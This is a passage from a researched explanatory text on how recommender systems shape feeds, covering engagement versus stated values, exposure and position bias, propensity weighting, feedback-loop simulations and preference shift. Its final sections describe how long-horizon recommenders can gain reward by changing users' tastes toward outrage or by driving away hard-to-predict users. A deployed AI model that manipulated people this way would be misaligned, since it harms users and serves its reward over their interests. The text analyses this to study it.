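Asking people about individual posts shows which ones they say they want, but not whether the feed fits what matters to them in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined that question in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. The researchers trained a language model on human judgements and used it to score how strongly each post expressed each value.

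The researchers calculated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach X's "For You" feed. The increase was largest for posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society. The ranking demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for all people and for nature.

They then compared these results with each person's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The values in posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with the user's own, while the values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15. People had chosen accounts that suited them fairly well, but the ranking tended to promote the posts from those accounts that suited them less.

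To find out why, the researchers recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours. The table shows how strongly people's own values correlated with the values in the posts they liked, reposted or replied to and, for comparison, with those in the posts selected by the ranking.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
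| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People liked and reposted what matched their values but often replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that when users reply to posts they object to, the ranker shows them more of those posts, and that Democrats either reply this way more often or come across more posts they object to. In a second, preregistered study, they again found that the ranking suited Democrats less well, but this time the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

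This is why the researchers place part of the conflict within users themselves. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says that people seek content that fits their values but react to content that provokes them. It also says that users are more likely to engage with what they disagree with. That overstates the data, because likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, went mostly to posts that fitted people's values.

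The explanation is plausible and agrees with X's account of angry replies, but the study didn't test it experimentally. The records with scored values contained only 961 acts of engagement, by 149 people. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65. A mismatch in values also doesn't prove that someone dislikes a post, since a person who puts caring first may still want to read about crime in the neighbourhood. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that feeds matched too closely to people's values could become echo chambers, much as Milli and colleagues' reordered tweets had begun to do.

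### Facebook's 2018 change

If some kinds of engagement reflect what users value better than others, a platform could try giving those more weight. Facebook did this in 2018, when it began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), such as conversations between friends and relatives. It still ranked posts by predicted behaviour, but emphasised behaviour it considered more worthwhile than passive scrolling.

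Leaked internal documents, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, contain some of the results. Facebook withheld the change from a random group of users and compared them with everyone else. In one 2018 test, MSI raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent, which would be an increase from 2,000 people to about 2,010, for example. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. According to a 2019 document, differences in whether people found the feed relevant, and in whether it showed them people who were important to them, were barely statistically significant or not significant at all, despite large samples.

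By these measures, a major change in the ranking's goal did almost nothing for users. But the comparison could detect only the ranking's direct effects on individuals. Publishers who learned that comments now brought them readers could write more provocative posts, which people in both groups would see. This kind of experiment would miss any harm or benefit that both groups shared.

Another internal analysis, from 2019, found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score low on Facebook's own quality scale. A 2020 analysis found that users more often rated posts "bad for the world" if they were among the 1 or 2 percent that reached the most people. Neither analysis isolates the effect of MSI. In 2021, however, Facebook stopped using "our prediction that someone will comment on it or share it" to promote political posts. A comment can be a birthday wish or an insult,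 and the company evidently decided that, for political posts, a predicted comment was no longer a good sign.

### The case for engagement

Engagement is still useful. In the 2026 study, likes and reposts matched people's values reasonably well, and participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Milli and colleagues would keep using engagement but give stated preferences more weight than they have now.

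Surveys also have serious weaknesses. Meta collects thousands of answers a day about its videos, but billions of people use its apps. Platforms therefore train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at only about 0.2. People who respond to surveys also differ from those who ignore them.

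The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. Participants at the workshop had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

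Defenders of engagement can also point out that platforms no longer optimize for clicks alone. When YouTube began to reward viewing time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. Whether people return, known as retention, may be a better guide to value than what they do during a visit. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to choose items matched to what they actually wanted than items matched to what they ideally wanted, and enjoyed them more. With the former, however, they felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again.

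The two-selves model partly supports this argument, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But the woman in the example would return whether eight videos gave her a benefit of 2 or 8. Her return shows only that she expects the app to be better than the alternative, and it doesn't show even that if she opens the app from habit or because of a notification.

### What platforms have disclosed about other signals

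Some of the best evidence against relying on short-term engagement comes from platforms' own long experiments. Facebook removed several quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, including one that lowered clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active. YouTube got a similar result when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. In both cases, a test of a week or two would probably have shown higher engagement without the quality measures.

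Dislikes are also informative, though people rarely express them. When Facebook used taps on the X in the corner of a post to predict what people wouldn't like, the share who called posts worth their time rose by 3.3 percent, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, whose commentary also covers small services such as Dailymotion and Sparkable, calls the practice "far from pervasive". In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for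 this.

Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) explains that the company's rankings combine predictions of behaviour with feedback from surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer system for short videos. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. A small model then learns to predict the answers from the main ranker's existing predictions about likes, viewing time and other behaviour. The system therefore still relies on engagement, which the surveys help Meta to interpret.

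When Meta's old rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A new model, trained to predict users' survey ratings, raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.8 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure for it. Higher ratings are to be expected from a model trained to predict them. The rise in engagement is more surprising, and it suggests that a platform can listen to users without losing their attention. The survey model is still one input among many, however, and a video with a high predicted rating gets only a "modest boost".

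In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and their colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions to find which best predicts retention. The questions asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries, and weighted them to correct for differences between people who responded and people who didn't. The question about returning was a better predictor of whether people came back the next day than the other two questions or engagement. When the team added it to the ranking for 14 days, retention and content quality improved.

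But the question that best predicts return visits may not be the best measure of benefit. Bakhshi and colleagues compared people's intention to return with their judgement that videos were worth their time. The average correlation was 0.69 for videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself, and 0.51 for those about celebrities, fashion and technology. A feed ranked by intention to return could favour videos that people will come back for but don't consider worth their time, especially on the last three subjects.

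## How recommendations become the system's own training data

A ranker's training data depend on its own earlier recommendations, whether engineers train it to predict clicks or survey answers. The platform can count clicks only on items it has shown, and it can ask people whether a video was worth their time only after showing them the video.

### An error that the data can't reveal

Suppose a video app has two new clips, A and B, and 10 percent of viewers would click on each. The app shows each clip 20 times. A gets three clicks and B gets one. A clip like B would get one click or none by chance in about 39 percent of such trials, but the app now estimates A's click rate at 15 percent and B's at 5 percent.

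If the app always shows the clip with the higher estimate, the next viewer gets A. As more people see A, its estimate falls towards the correct 10 percent. But that is still higher than B's 5 percent, so the app keeps showing A and B's estimate stays the same. The app would show B again only if A's estimate fell to 5 percent by chance, and the probability of that ever happening is only about 3 percent.

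Engineers who checked the app's accuracy would probably miss the problem, because they would compare its predictions with the clicks on the clips it showed, and its prediction for A would be right. When the app overrates a clip, it shows the clip and collects data that correct the estimate, but it collects no data on the clips it underrates. A system that always picks the highest estimate from a pool of millions will therefore leave many good items unseen.

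Researchers call this distortion exposure bias. It gets worse when a model treats items a user never saw as items the user didn't want. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) identifies this as the source of the bias. For example, a model may treat a thousand woodworking clips as unwanted by the woman who likes woodworking, because the app never showed them to her.

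Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), point out that such data would be lopsided even without a recommender, because people mostly choose films they expect to like. Recommendations make the imbalance worse. They also cause what the paper calls preference pollution. As in the 2003 experiment described earlier, people who see an artificially raised prediction tend to give higher ratings. Collecting ratings of more items wouldn't solve this, because the ratings themselves have changed.

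### Exploration and its cost

The simplest remedy for exposure bias is exploration, which means sometimes showing items that don't have the highest estimates to learn about them. Suppose the app now picks a clip at random on 10 percent of visits and shows the current leader on the rest. While A leads, B gets half of the random showings, or 5 percent of all visits. With average luck, the estimates change as follows.

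| Visits since the first trial | Total showings of B | Clicks on B | Estimate for B | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 200 | 30 | 2 | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 70 | 6 | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 520 | 51 | 9.8% | 10.0% |

In practice, B's estimate would move less smoothly and might pass A's early on. The app would then show B on 95 percent of visits and quickly collect much more data about it. Over time, the two clips would take turns in the lead, as they should if they are equally good.

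Exploration loses no clicks here because the clips are equally good. If only 2 percent of viewers would click on B, the app would lose about four of its roughly 100 clicks per 1,000 visits by continuing to show it. If 20 percent would click, the app's data would show this within about 1,000 visits, and the app could then nearly double its clicks. An app that never explored would miss those extra clicks indefinitely.

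Real services have far more than two items, and most randomly chosen videos would bore most people. Services can bore fewer people by exploring among plausible candidates. X does this when it lifts one little-seen post to around fifteenth place, since the post has already passed through retrieval and ranking.

The right amount of exploration may also depend on the user. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) used language models to judge lists of ten recommendations with and without exploratory items. When the system had only ten items from a user's history, the judges chose the lists without exploration 62 percent of the time. With 50 items, they chose the exploratory lists 61 percent of the time. This makes sense, because a system with more data about someone can make better guesses about what else to try. But the experiment doesn't show what real users would prefer.

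The users who see the test items experience the downsides of exploration, while the benefits go largely to other users and to creators. A platform that judges each change by a two-week test may explore too little, because the downsides appear immediately and the benefits come later.

### Position and popularity

Even among the items a system shows, clicks depend on where an item appears, an effect called position bias. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured it by showing 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's "popular" feed, each with ten posts. From each, participants picked one to three posts they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the order, so different people saw the same post in different places but with mostly the same neighbours.

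Moving a post from first place to somewhere between sixth and tenth reduced its odds of being picked by about 40 percent. A post that a quarter of people would pick when it was first would be picked by about a sixth of them in those lower positions. Yet only 4.6 percent of participants named position as a reason for their choices, and position did not significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the posts were.

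Participants saw static screenshots and had to pick something from each one, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real feed. But if a ranker's training data don't account for position, the ranker will treat some of the advantage of first place as quality and put the same posts first again.

Full-screen video apps have less of this problem. They play one video at a time, so a user has to consider each one at least briefly before swiping it away. A swipe is therefore better evidence of dislike than an unclicked suggestion at the bottom of a shopping page. But it still provides no information about videos the app didn't play.

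Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' interest in them justifies. The model has plenty of evidence about who likes a song with a million plays, but almost none for a song with ten. When it knows little about a user, the safest prediction is often a popular song. If the user plays it, the song becomes more popular still.

### Correcting the data with propensity weights

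A system can reduce these biases by weighting its data as well as by collecting more. The propensity of an item is the probability that the system would show it to a given user. Inverse propensity weighting divides each observation by this probability, as in the earlier example of the superhero film and the thriller. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the general formula, which in the notation used earlier is:

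estimated value of policy π = (1/n) × Σ [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] × r

Here n is the number of logged visits, and r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would show item a in context x, and the denominator is the same probability under the old policy. The formula gives extra weight to items the new policy would show more often than the old one did.

Suppose the app with the two clips logs 1,000 visits while A leads. It shows A about 950 times and gets 95 clicks, and it shows B about 50 times and gets five. The raw totals make A look nineteen times as popular. To estimate the click rate if it always showed B, the app divides B's five clicks by 0.05, the probability of showing B. This gives 100 clicks in 1,000 visits, or 10 percent. For A, it divides 95 clicks by 0.95 and also gets 100 clicks, or 10 percent.

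The weakness of the method is its variance, which is how much the estimate changes by chance from one log to another. If B got eight clicks instead of five, its estimate would be 16 percent, and with two clicks it would be 4 percent. The typical error is about 4.5 percentage points for B and about 1 point for A.

The problem is worse when propensities are smaller. If the app showed an equally good clip with a probability of only 1 in 1,000, each click on it would count 1,000 times. In about nine logs out of ten, the clip would get no clicks and the estimate would be zero, while in most of the others it would get one click and the estimate would be 100 percent. The estimates would average the correct 10 percent over many logs, but a single log would be useless for estimating the click rate.

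Engineers often limit large weights with clipping, which sets a minimum for the propensity in the formula. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) shows that clipping always reduces the variance but introduces bias. With a minimum of 0.01, a click on the rarely shown clip would count 100 times instead of 1,000. The estimate would vary much less, but its average would be 1 percent instead of 10 percent. Clipping therefore restores some of the original disadvantage for rarely shown items.

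The system also needs the propensities, which are easy to obtain if it randomises some choices and records the probabilities. Many researchers use public datasets without these records, so they estimate an item's exposure from its popularity. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), choosing suitable propensity values remains a major challenge. An item may be popular because the system showed it often or because people like it, and a formula based on popularity alone can't separate the two causes.

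Weighting can make better use of the data from exploration, but it can't replace exploration because it provides no information about items the system never shows.

### Simulating two years of retraining

The effects of this loop on a whole market are hard to observe because researchers rarely have access to a platform's data and can't run the same market twice. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated the loop in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They tested eight recommendation algorithms using the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm.

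The researchers trained and tuned each algorithm on six months of real data, then simulated the next two years. On each day, a simulated customer bought as many items as the real customer had bought that day, but the simulation determined which ones. They retrained the algorithm every month on the simulated purchases.

The main setting was the adoption rate, the probability that a customer chose one of the algorithm's 20 recommendations. The researchers tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A customer who did not choose a recommendation chose from a separate set, made up of 40 percent items popular with everyone, 40 percent the customer's own past favourites and 20 percent items new to the customer.

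They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It adds up the differences between all pairs of items and scales the total:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄)

In this formula, wᵢ is the number of purchases of item i, d is the number of items and w̄ is the average number of purchases per item. If four items sell five units each, G is 0. If one sells 17 and the others sell one each, G is 0.6. A higher G means less diversity, and the maximum is close to 1. The researchers calculated a collective coefficient for total sales and an individual coefficient for each customer's purchases.

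#### Collective concentration

On the Amazon data, recommendations generally concentrated total sales. The effect was largest for an algorithm called SpectralCF. After two simulated years, the collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 in the simulation with no adoption and 0.95 in the one with full adoption. Concentration also rose over the course of the simulations, but more slowly towards the end.

In the initial test, SpectralCF's top-ten recommendations for all customers together covered about 25 of the catalogue's 1,448 items, or less than 2 percent. When the researchers raised the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8, sales of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36 percent, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86 percent. For SpectralCF and two other algorithms, the average overlap between two customers' purchases was more than twice as high at full adoption as at no adoption.

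The choice of algorithm made a large difference. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a customer has already bought, sent more purchases to niche products. On Last.fm, the collective coefficient changed little with adoption under any algorithm. In an earlier version of the simulation, described in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the most accurate algorithm made customers less alike at full adoption, so accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety.

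#### The diversity paradox

Some earlier studies found that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but total consumption less varied, a pattern researchers call the diversity paradox. For example, if ten customers with different habits all start buying the same two bestsellers as well, each has a more varied basket, but the bestsellers take a larger share of total sales. The 2025 paper cites a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that found this pattern on a shopping site.

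Barlacchi and colleagues found something similar when they compared adoption rates at the end of the simulations. On Last.fm, higher adoption made individual listening clearly more diverse under every algorithm. On Amazon, the effect was weaker and less consistent. But when they held the adoption rate constant and followed the customers over time, individual diversity fell in every case. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory because the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

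That conclusion goes further than the results support. Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) report that individual diversity fell at every adoption rate they tested and followed a similar course at each. One of those rates was zero, at which customers choose without any influence from the recommender. If diversity falls even then, recommendations can't be the cause. Comparing adoption rates isolates the effect of recommendations, much as a control group does in an experiment, and in that comparison recommendations mostly increased individual diversity.

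The rules for independent choices may explain part of the fall, since they favour customers' own past favourites and products that are already popular. The measure may explain more. Suppose someone buys coffee and one product they have never bought before every week. After two weeks, they have bought two coffees and two other products, and their Gini coefficient is 0.17. After a year of the same behaviour, they have bought 52 coffees and 52 other products, and the coefficient is 0.48. If purchases accumulate in this way, the rising coefficient will indicate falling diversity even though the person tries something new every week.

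The individual coefficient also leaves out items a person has never bought, so someone who buys only two products, in equal amounts, scores 0, which counts as perfect diversity. The results on collective concentration are therefore more informative than those on individual narrowing, but they come from simulated customers who ignore price and brand.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

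In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) study one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the company asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

The company randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to a treatment group. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, the ranker added a small bonus to the scores of the sleep clips. The bonus stopped once one clip had appeared in the user's feed. The control group got the usual ranking. Luo and colleagues then compared 100,000 users from each group.

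About 18 percent of the treatment group received a sleep clip, compared with 2 percent of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. These averages include the many treated users who never received a clip. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93 percent among users who received a clip only because of the bonus.

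The effect continued after the company removed the bonus. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week. The bonus couldn't reach users who never opened the app at night during the campaign, and they showed no difference.

Luo and colleagues explain the result as forced exploration. In their account, the ranker had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and therefore shown them few celebrity videos. This left it with little data to correct the mistake, just as the app in the first example had no new data on clip B. When the campaign showed these users a celebrity, they responded, and the ranker began to choose videos that suited them better.

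Their model also explains why ordinary use might not correct such an error. Suppose a user would ideally like 30 percent of the feed to be about celebrities, but the system's estimate is 10 percent. The new estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true preference

The weight ω is larger when the new data are more informative. If ordinary use gives a weight of 0.1, the estimate rises to only 12 percent. If the campaign gives a weight of 0.5, it rises to 20 percent. The model assumes that the platform changes its policy only when the estimate has moved far enough to justify the trouble. With a threshold of 5 points, ordinary use would change nothing, but the campaign would change the feed. (These numbers are invented.)

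In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9 percent larger in the treatment group than in the control group, while books' share was 2.4 percent smaller. These are relative changes, so the share for games rose only from about 3.9 percent of the feed to 4.1 percent. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' earlier feeds generally gained the most.

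Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers inferred what the ranker had learned from its output. Users became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, which fits better matching overall. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity videos, another explanation the researchers considered, the increase should have been largest in related categories. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the clips could also have strengthened people's attachment to the app, although viewing of live streams didn't increase.

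Other details fit the theory less well. Games gained more than celebrity entertainment did. The theory also predicts that the feed should change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates had that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. People who stay up later may also watch different things at night, which would change their feeds even if the ranker had learned nothing about celebrities.

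Whatever the mechanism, the experiment shows the danger of judging an intervention only by whether people saw it. The company showed more people a reminder to sleep, and those people then spent more time on the app at night. The loop also complicates the comparison with the control group. Both groups' behaviour trains the same models, so some of what the ranker learned from the treatment group may have affected the control group's feeds, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

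### What creators have reason to make

Creators respond to the ranking too, which changes the pool of items the system learns from. Many depend on views and followers for their income. Gurjar and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that users who suddenly became popular posted more often, and that their new posts resembled the ones that had brought them attention.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examined which accounts Twitter's ranking favoured in February 2023. It reanalysed the feeds from Milli and colleagues' audit, using a balanced group of 376 left-leaning and right-leaning participants. The ranked feeds contained posts from about 11,800 accounts, compared with 22,900 in the chronological feeds. Elon Musk's account appeared in about 48 percent of participants' ranked feeds and 25 percent of their chronological ones.

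Accounts that posted more agitating content tended to gain visibility in the ranked feed, as did accounts that Musk replied to or reposted. Right-leaning accounts also gained more than others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for these factors and verification status. The study is descriptive, so it can't establish that agitating posts caused the gains. But a user who compared the reach of calm and agitating posts might well conclude that they did, and write more agitating ones.

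#### A model of clickbait

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models these incentives as a game in which creators compete for recommendations and can invest in quality or in tricks such as misleading headlines. Both increase engagement, but users put up with tricks only if the content is good enough.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a viewer's benefit from a video is its quality minus its tricks, and the viewer watches only if the benefit isn't negative. The platform ranks videos by engagement, which equals quality plus tricks. A creator with a video of quality 5 can add up to 5 units of tricks before viewers leave. Adding all 5 raises the video's engagement score from 5 to 10 but lowers the viewer's benefit from 5 to 0. A competitor who uses no tricks would need a video of quality 10 to match that score. If tricks take less effort than quality, creators who want to be recommended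 will keep adding them until any more would drive viewers away.

A video of quality 1 can carry only one unit of tricks, so tricks are most useful to creators who also make something good. The paper therefore finds that quality and tricks tend to rise together, and data from Twitter support this. This suggests that some of a platform's clickbait comes from people who make good content.

This connection can make remedies backfire. If a platform makes tricks harder to use, creators may also put less effort into quality, because one reason to improve a video was that it could then carry more tricks. The paper proves that the average quality of what people consume can fall as a result, and that users can be worse off with engagement-based ranking than with random recommendations. Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing from tricks and have little reason to improve quality. But even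 a video of quality 1 with no tricks gives the viewer more than the video above, whose tricks cancel out all its benefit.

Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than another method once creators adapt. An ordinary A/B test would not detect this, just as Facebook's comparison after its 2018 change would not have detected shifts in what publishers posted. The results show what can happen under the model's assumptions, but not how often it happens.

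#### Creators who leave

Some creators leave instead of adapting. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) illustrates this with three creators who are likely to leave if they get less than 10 percent of the total exposure. The first gets about 95 percent, the second about 5 percent and the third none. Under the example's formula, the second creator has about a 0.5 percent chance of staying. Users who liked that creator's work would lose it, and later data would not show that they missed it.

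The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum amount of exposure. That would save the second creator, who has a small audience, but it would also force the platform to recommend the third, whose work has little value for any user.

Careful exploration can help make that distinction. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, simulated a platform that introduces new items through an ordered series of pairwise comparisons. Creators were much more likely to get outcomes that reflected the quality of their work, and users were no less satisfied. In tests on MovieLens film data, the method worked best when a platform adopted it early. It helped less when the existing data were more biased.

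### AI-generated items in the pool

Generative AI makes it much cheaper to produce new items. Amazon now limits authors to self-publishing three books a day, a rule it introduced after concerns about AI, according to a news report listed in *After One-Click Video* (2026). The limit would hardly affect someone who writes books without AI.

AI-generated text also enters the data describing items. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) distinguishes reviews that users write with AI from those that platforms generate. A customer may ask a chatbot to polish a review, or a shop may offer a finished draft to someone who doesn't want to write one. Platforms can also add synthetic reviews to their training data without showing them to anyone. Recommender systems that use reviews to learn what customers think may then learn partly from what a language model would typically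 write about a product.

Researchers have begun to model competition between human and AI creators, and *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) summarises work on when the two can coexist and when they come into conflict. It also cites evidence that generative models perform worse when they train on AI-generated data, and argues that platforms will need to keep rewarding people for original work. None of these papers measures how much of a typical feed is AI-generated, so they give better evidence of how AI-generated items enter the pool than of how many there are.

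A larger supply also makes exploration harder, even if the new items are good. Suppose a platform sets aside a million showings a day to test new videos. With 10,000 new videos, each gets 100 showings, and one with a true click rate of 10 percent will almost certainly get some clicks. With 100,000 new videos and the same million showings, each gets only ten. A video with the same click rate then has about a 35 percent chance of getting no clicks at all, and a system that relies on those first results may never show it again.

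## How recommendations change users' preferences

Suppose the woman with the video app finished two woodworking clips a week in March and ten a week in June. Her viewing log would look the same under any of three explanations. She may have liked woodworking all along, and the system took three months to detect it. She may have come to like it. That would be a preference shift, which is a change over time in what a user wants, whatever its cause. Or she may be tired of comedy and go back to it in July.

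After the sleep campaign on the Chinese video app, it was similarly unclear whether the ranker had discovered users' interest in celebrities or increased it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a smaller example, in which two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical histories for them, but Alice is more likely to want an article about national politics.

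The app's developers could learn more by inserting woodworking clips at random moments, regardless of the app's predictions. If the woman finishes 40 percent of these clips in March and 40 percent in June, her taste has probably stayed the same and the feed has become better at matching it. If the figure rises from 10 to 40 percent, her taste has changed. To find out whether the change is only a mood, the developers could repeat the test after she has been away for a few weeks. Even a lasting change might be due to a friend who builds furniture, so they would also need a control group that got fewer woodworking clips.

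### A simple equation for changing tastes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a model in which people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Like the retrieval stage described earlier, it represents users and items as vectors:

new preferences = p + η × (p · q) × q, rescaled to length 1

- p is the user's current preferences.
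- q is the item the system shows.
- p · q is the user's affinity for the item, which runs from −1 (complete dislike) to 1 (a perfect match).
- η (eta) is how strongly one item affects the user.

Because of the rescaling, only the balance among the user's interests matters. Suppose the woman's preferences are 0.6 for woodworking and 0.8 for comedy, and η is 0.2. A pure woodworking clip has the vector (1, 0), so her affinity for it is 0.6. After one showing, her preferences are about 0.67 and 0.74. After ten, her affinity for woodworking is 0.98. Someone who starts with a slight dislike, an affinity of −0.1, dislikes woodworking more with each showing and reaches −0.53 after ten.

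Boredom has the opposite effect, but Dean and Morgenstern's model leaves it out. A negative η would model it crudely. With η = −0.2, ten clips would reduce the woman's affinity for woodworking from 0.6 to 0.08. But the equation has no term for recovery, so her interest would never return after a break.

In this model, a system can get high ratings with almost no information about the user. It only has to find one item for which she has a positive affinity and keep showing it, and she will come to love it. An engineer looking at the ratings would overestimate how well the system predicts her taste, because it had only detected that she didn't dislike woodworking.

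In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, researchers at Facebook (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar process with many items. They assumed that users drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them, and found that, without outside intervention, preferences never settle. A small initial liking for one category leads to more and more recommendations from it, even if the category makes up a small part of the pool. The effect is weaker when the system chooses items more randomly instead of sticking closely to those it scores highest.

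The researchers also ran an experiment on a real video service. They ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for users who consistently saw many of them. These users then saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2 percent. This is good evidence that the platform could reduce exposure without losing engagement. It doesn't show that the earlier recommendations had increased anyone's taste for the videos. The researchers report only what people saw and did, and the result would be the same if the ranker had overestimated a fixed taste.

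### Why a longer horizon rewards changing the user

A myopic policy maximises the reward from the next choice, while a long-horizon policy maximises the total reward over many choices. If recommendations can change what users respond to, the two policies can recommend different items.

Suppose a feed can show calm items or outrage items. Calm items always earn an average reward of 0.6. Outrage items earn 0.4 at first, but each one shown makes the user respond more strongly to the next, which raises their average reward by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9.

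| Rounds | Total from calm items | Total from outrage items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

A policy that maximizes total reward over the next three rounds shows calm items, but one that maximizes it over the next ten shows outrage items, because they change the user in a way that brings enough reward later to make up for the lower rewards at first. This can happen without anyone intending it. The engineers may have asked only for more engagement over the whole visit, and the software needs no concept of outrage or of a changed person. It only has to calculate that one sequence of items produces more reward than another.

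Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, γ (gamma), which multiplies the reward once for each round of delay. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost fully. In this example, outrage yields more discounted reward if γ is above about 0.71.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result for a simple class of models in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed user than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, changing the user is the best policy once the horizon is long enough. In the example, the averages are 0.9 for the changed user and 0.6 for the unchanged one. If outrage items had never earned more than 0.55, recommending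 them would not have been the best policy over any horizon.

A recommender's incentive to change users' tastes depends on whether some tastes are more profitable than others. That seems likely, since some people respond more strongly or predictably than others, and a service has more material for some tastes. A system can also profit by changing who its users are. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a recommender can become more accurate by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

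A longer horizon can also protect users. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but makes people trust the service less, and a myopic system does not account for that loss. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### An algorithm that learned to polarise simulated users

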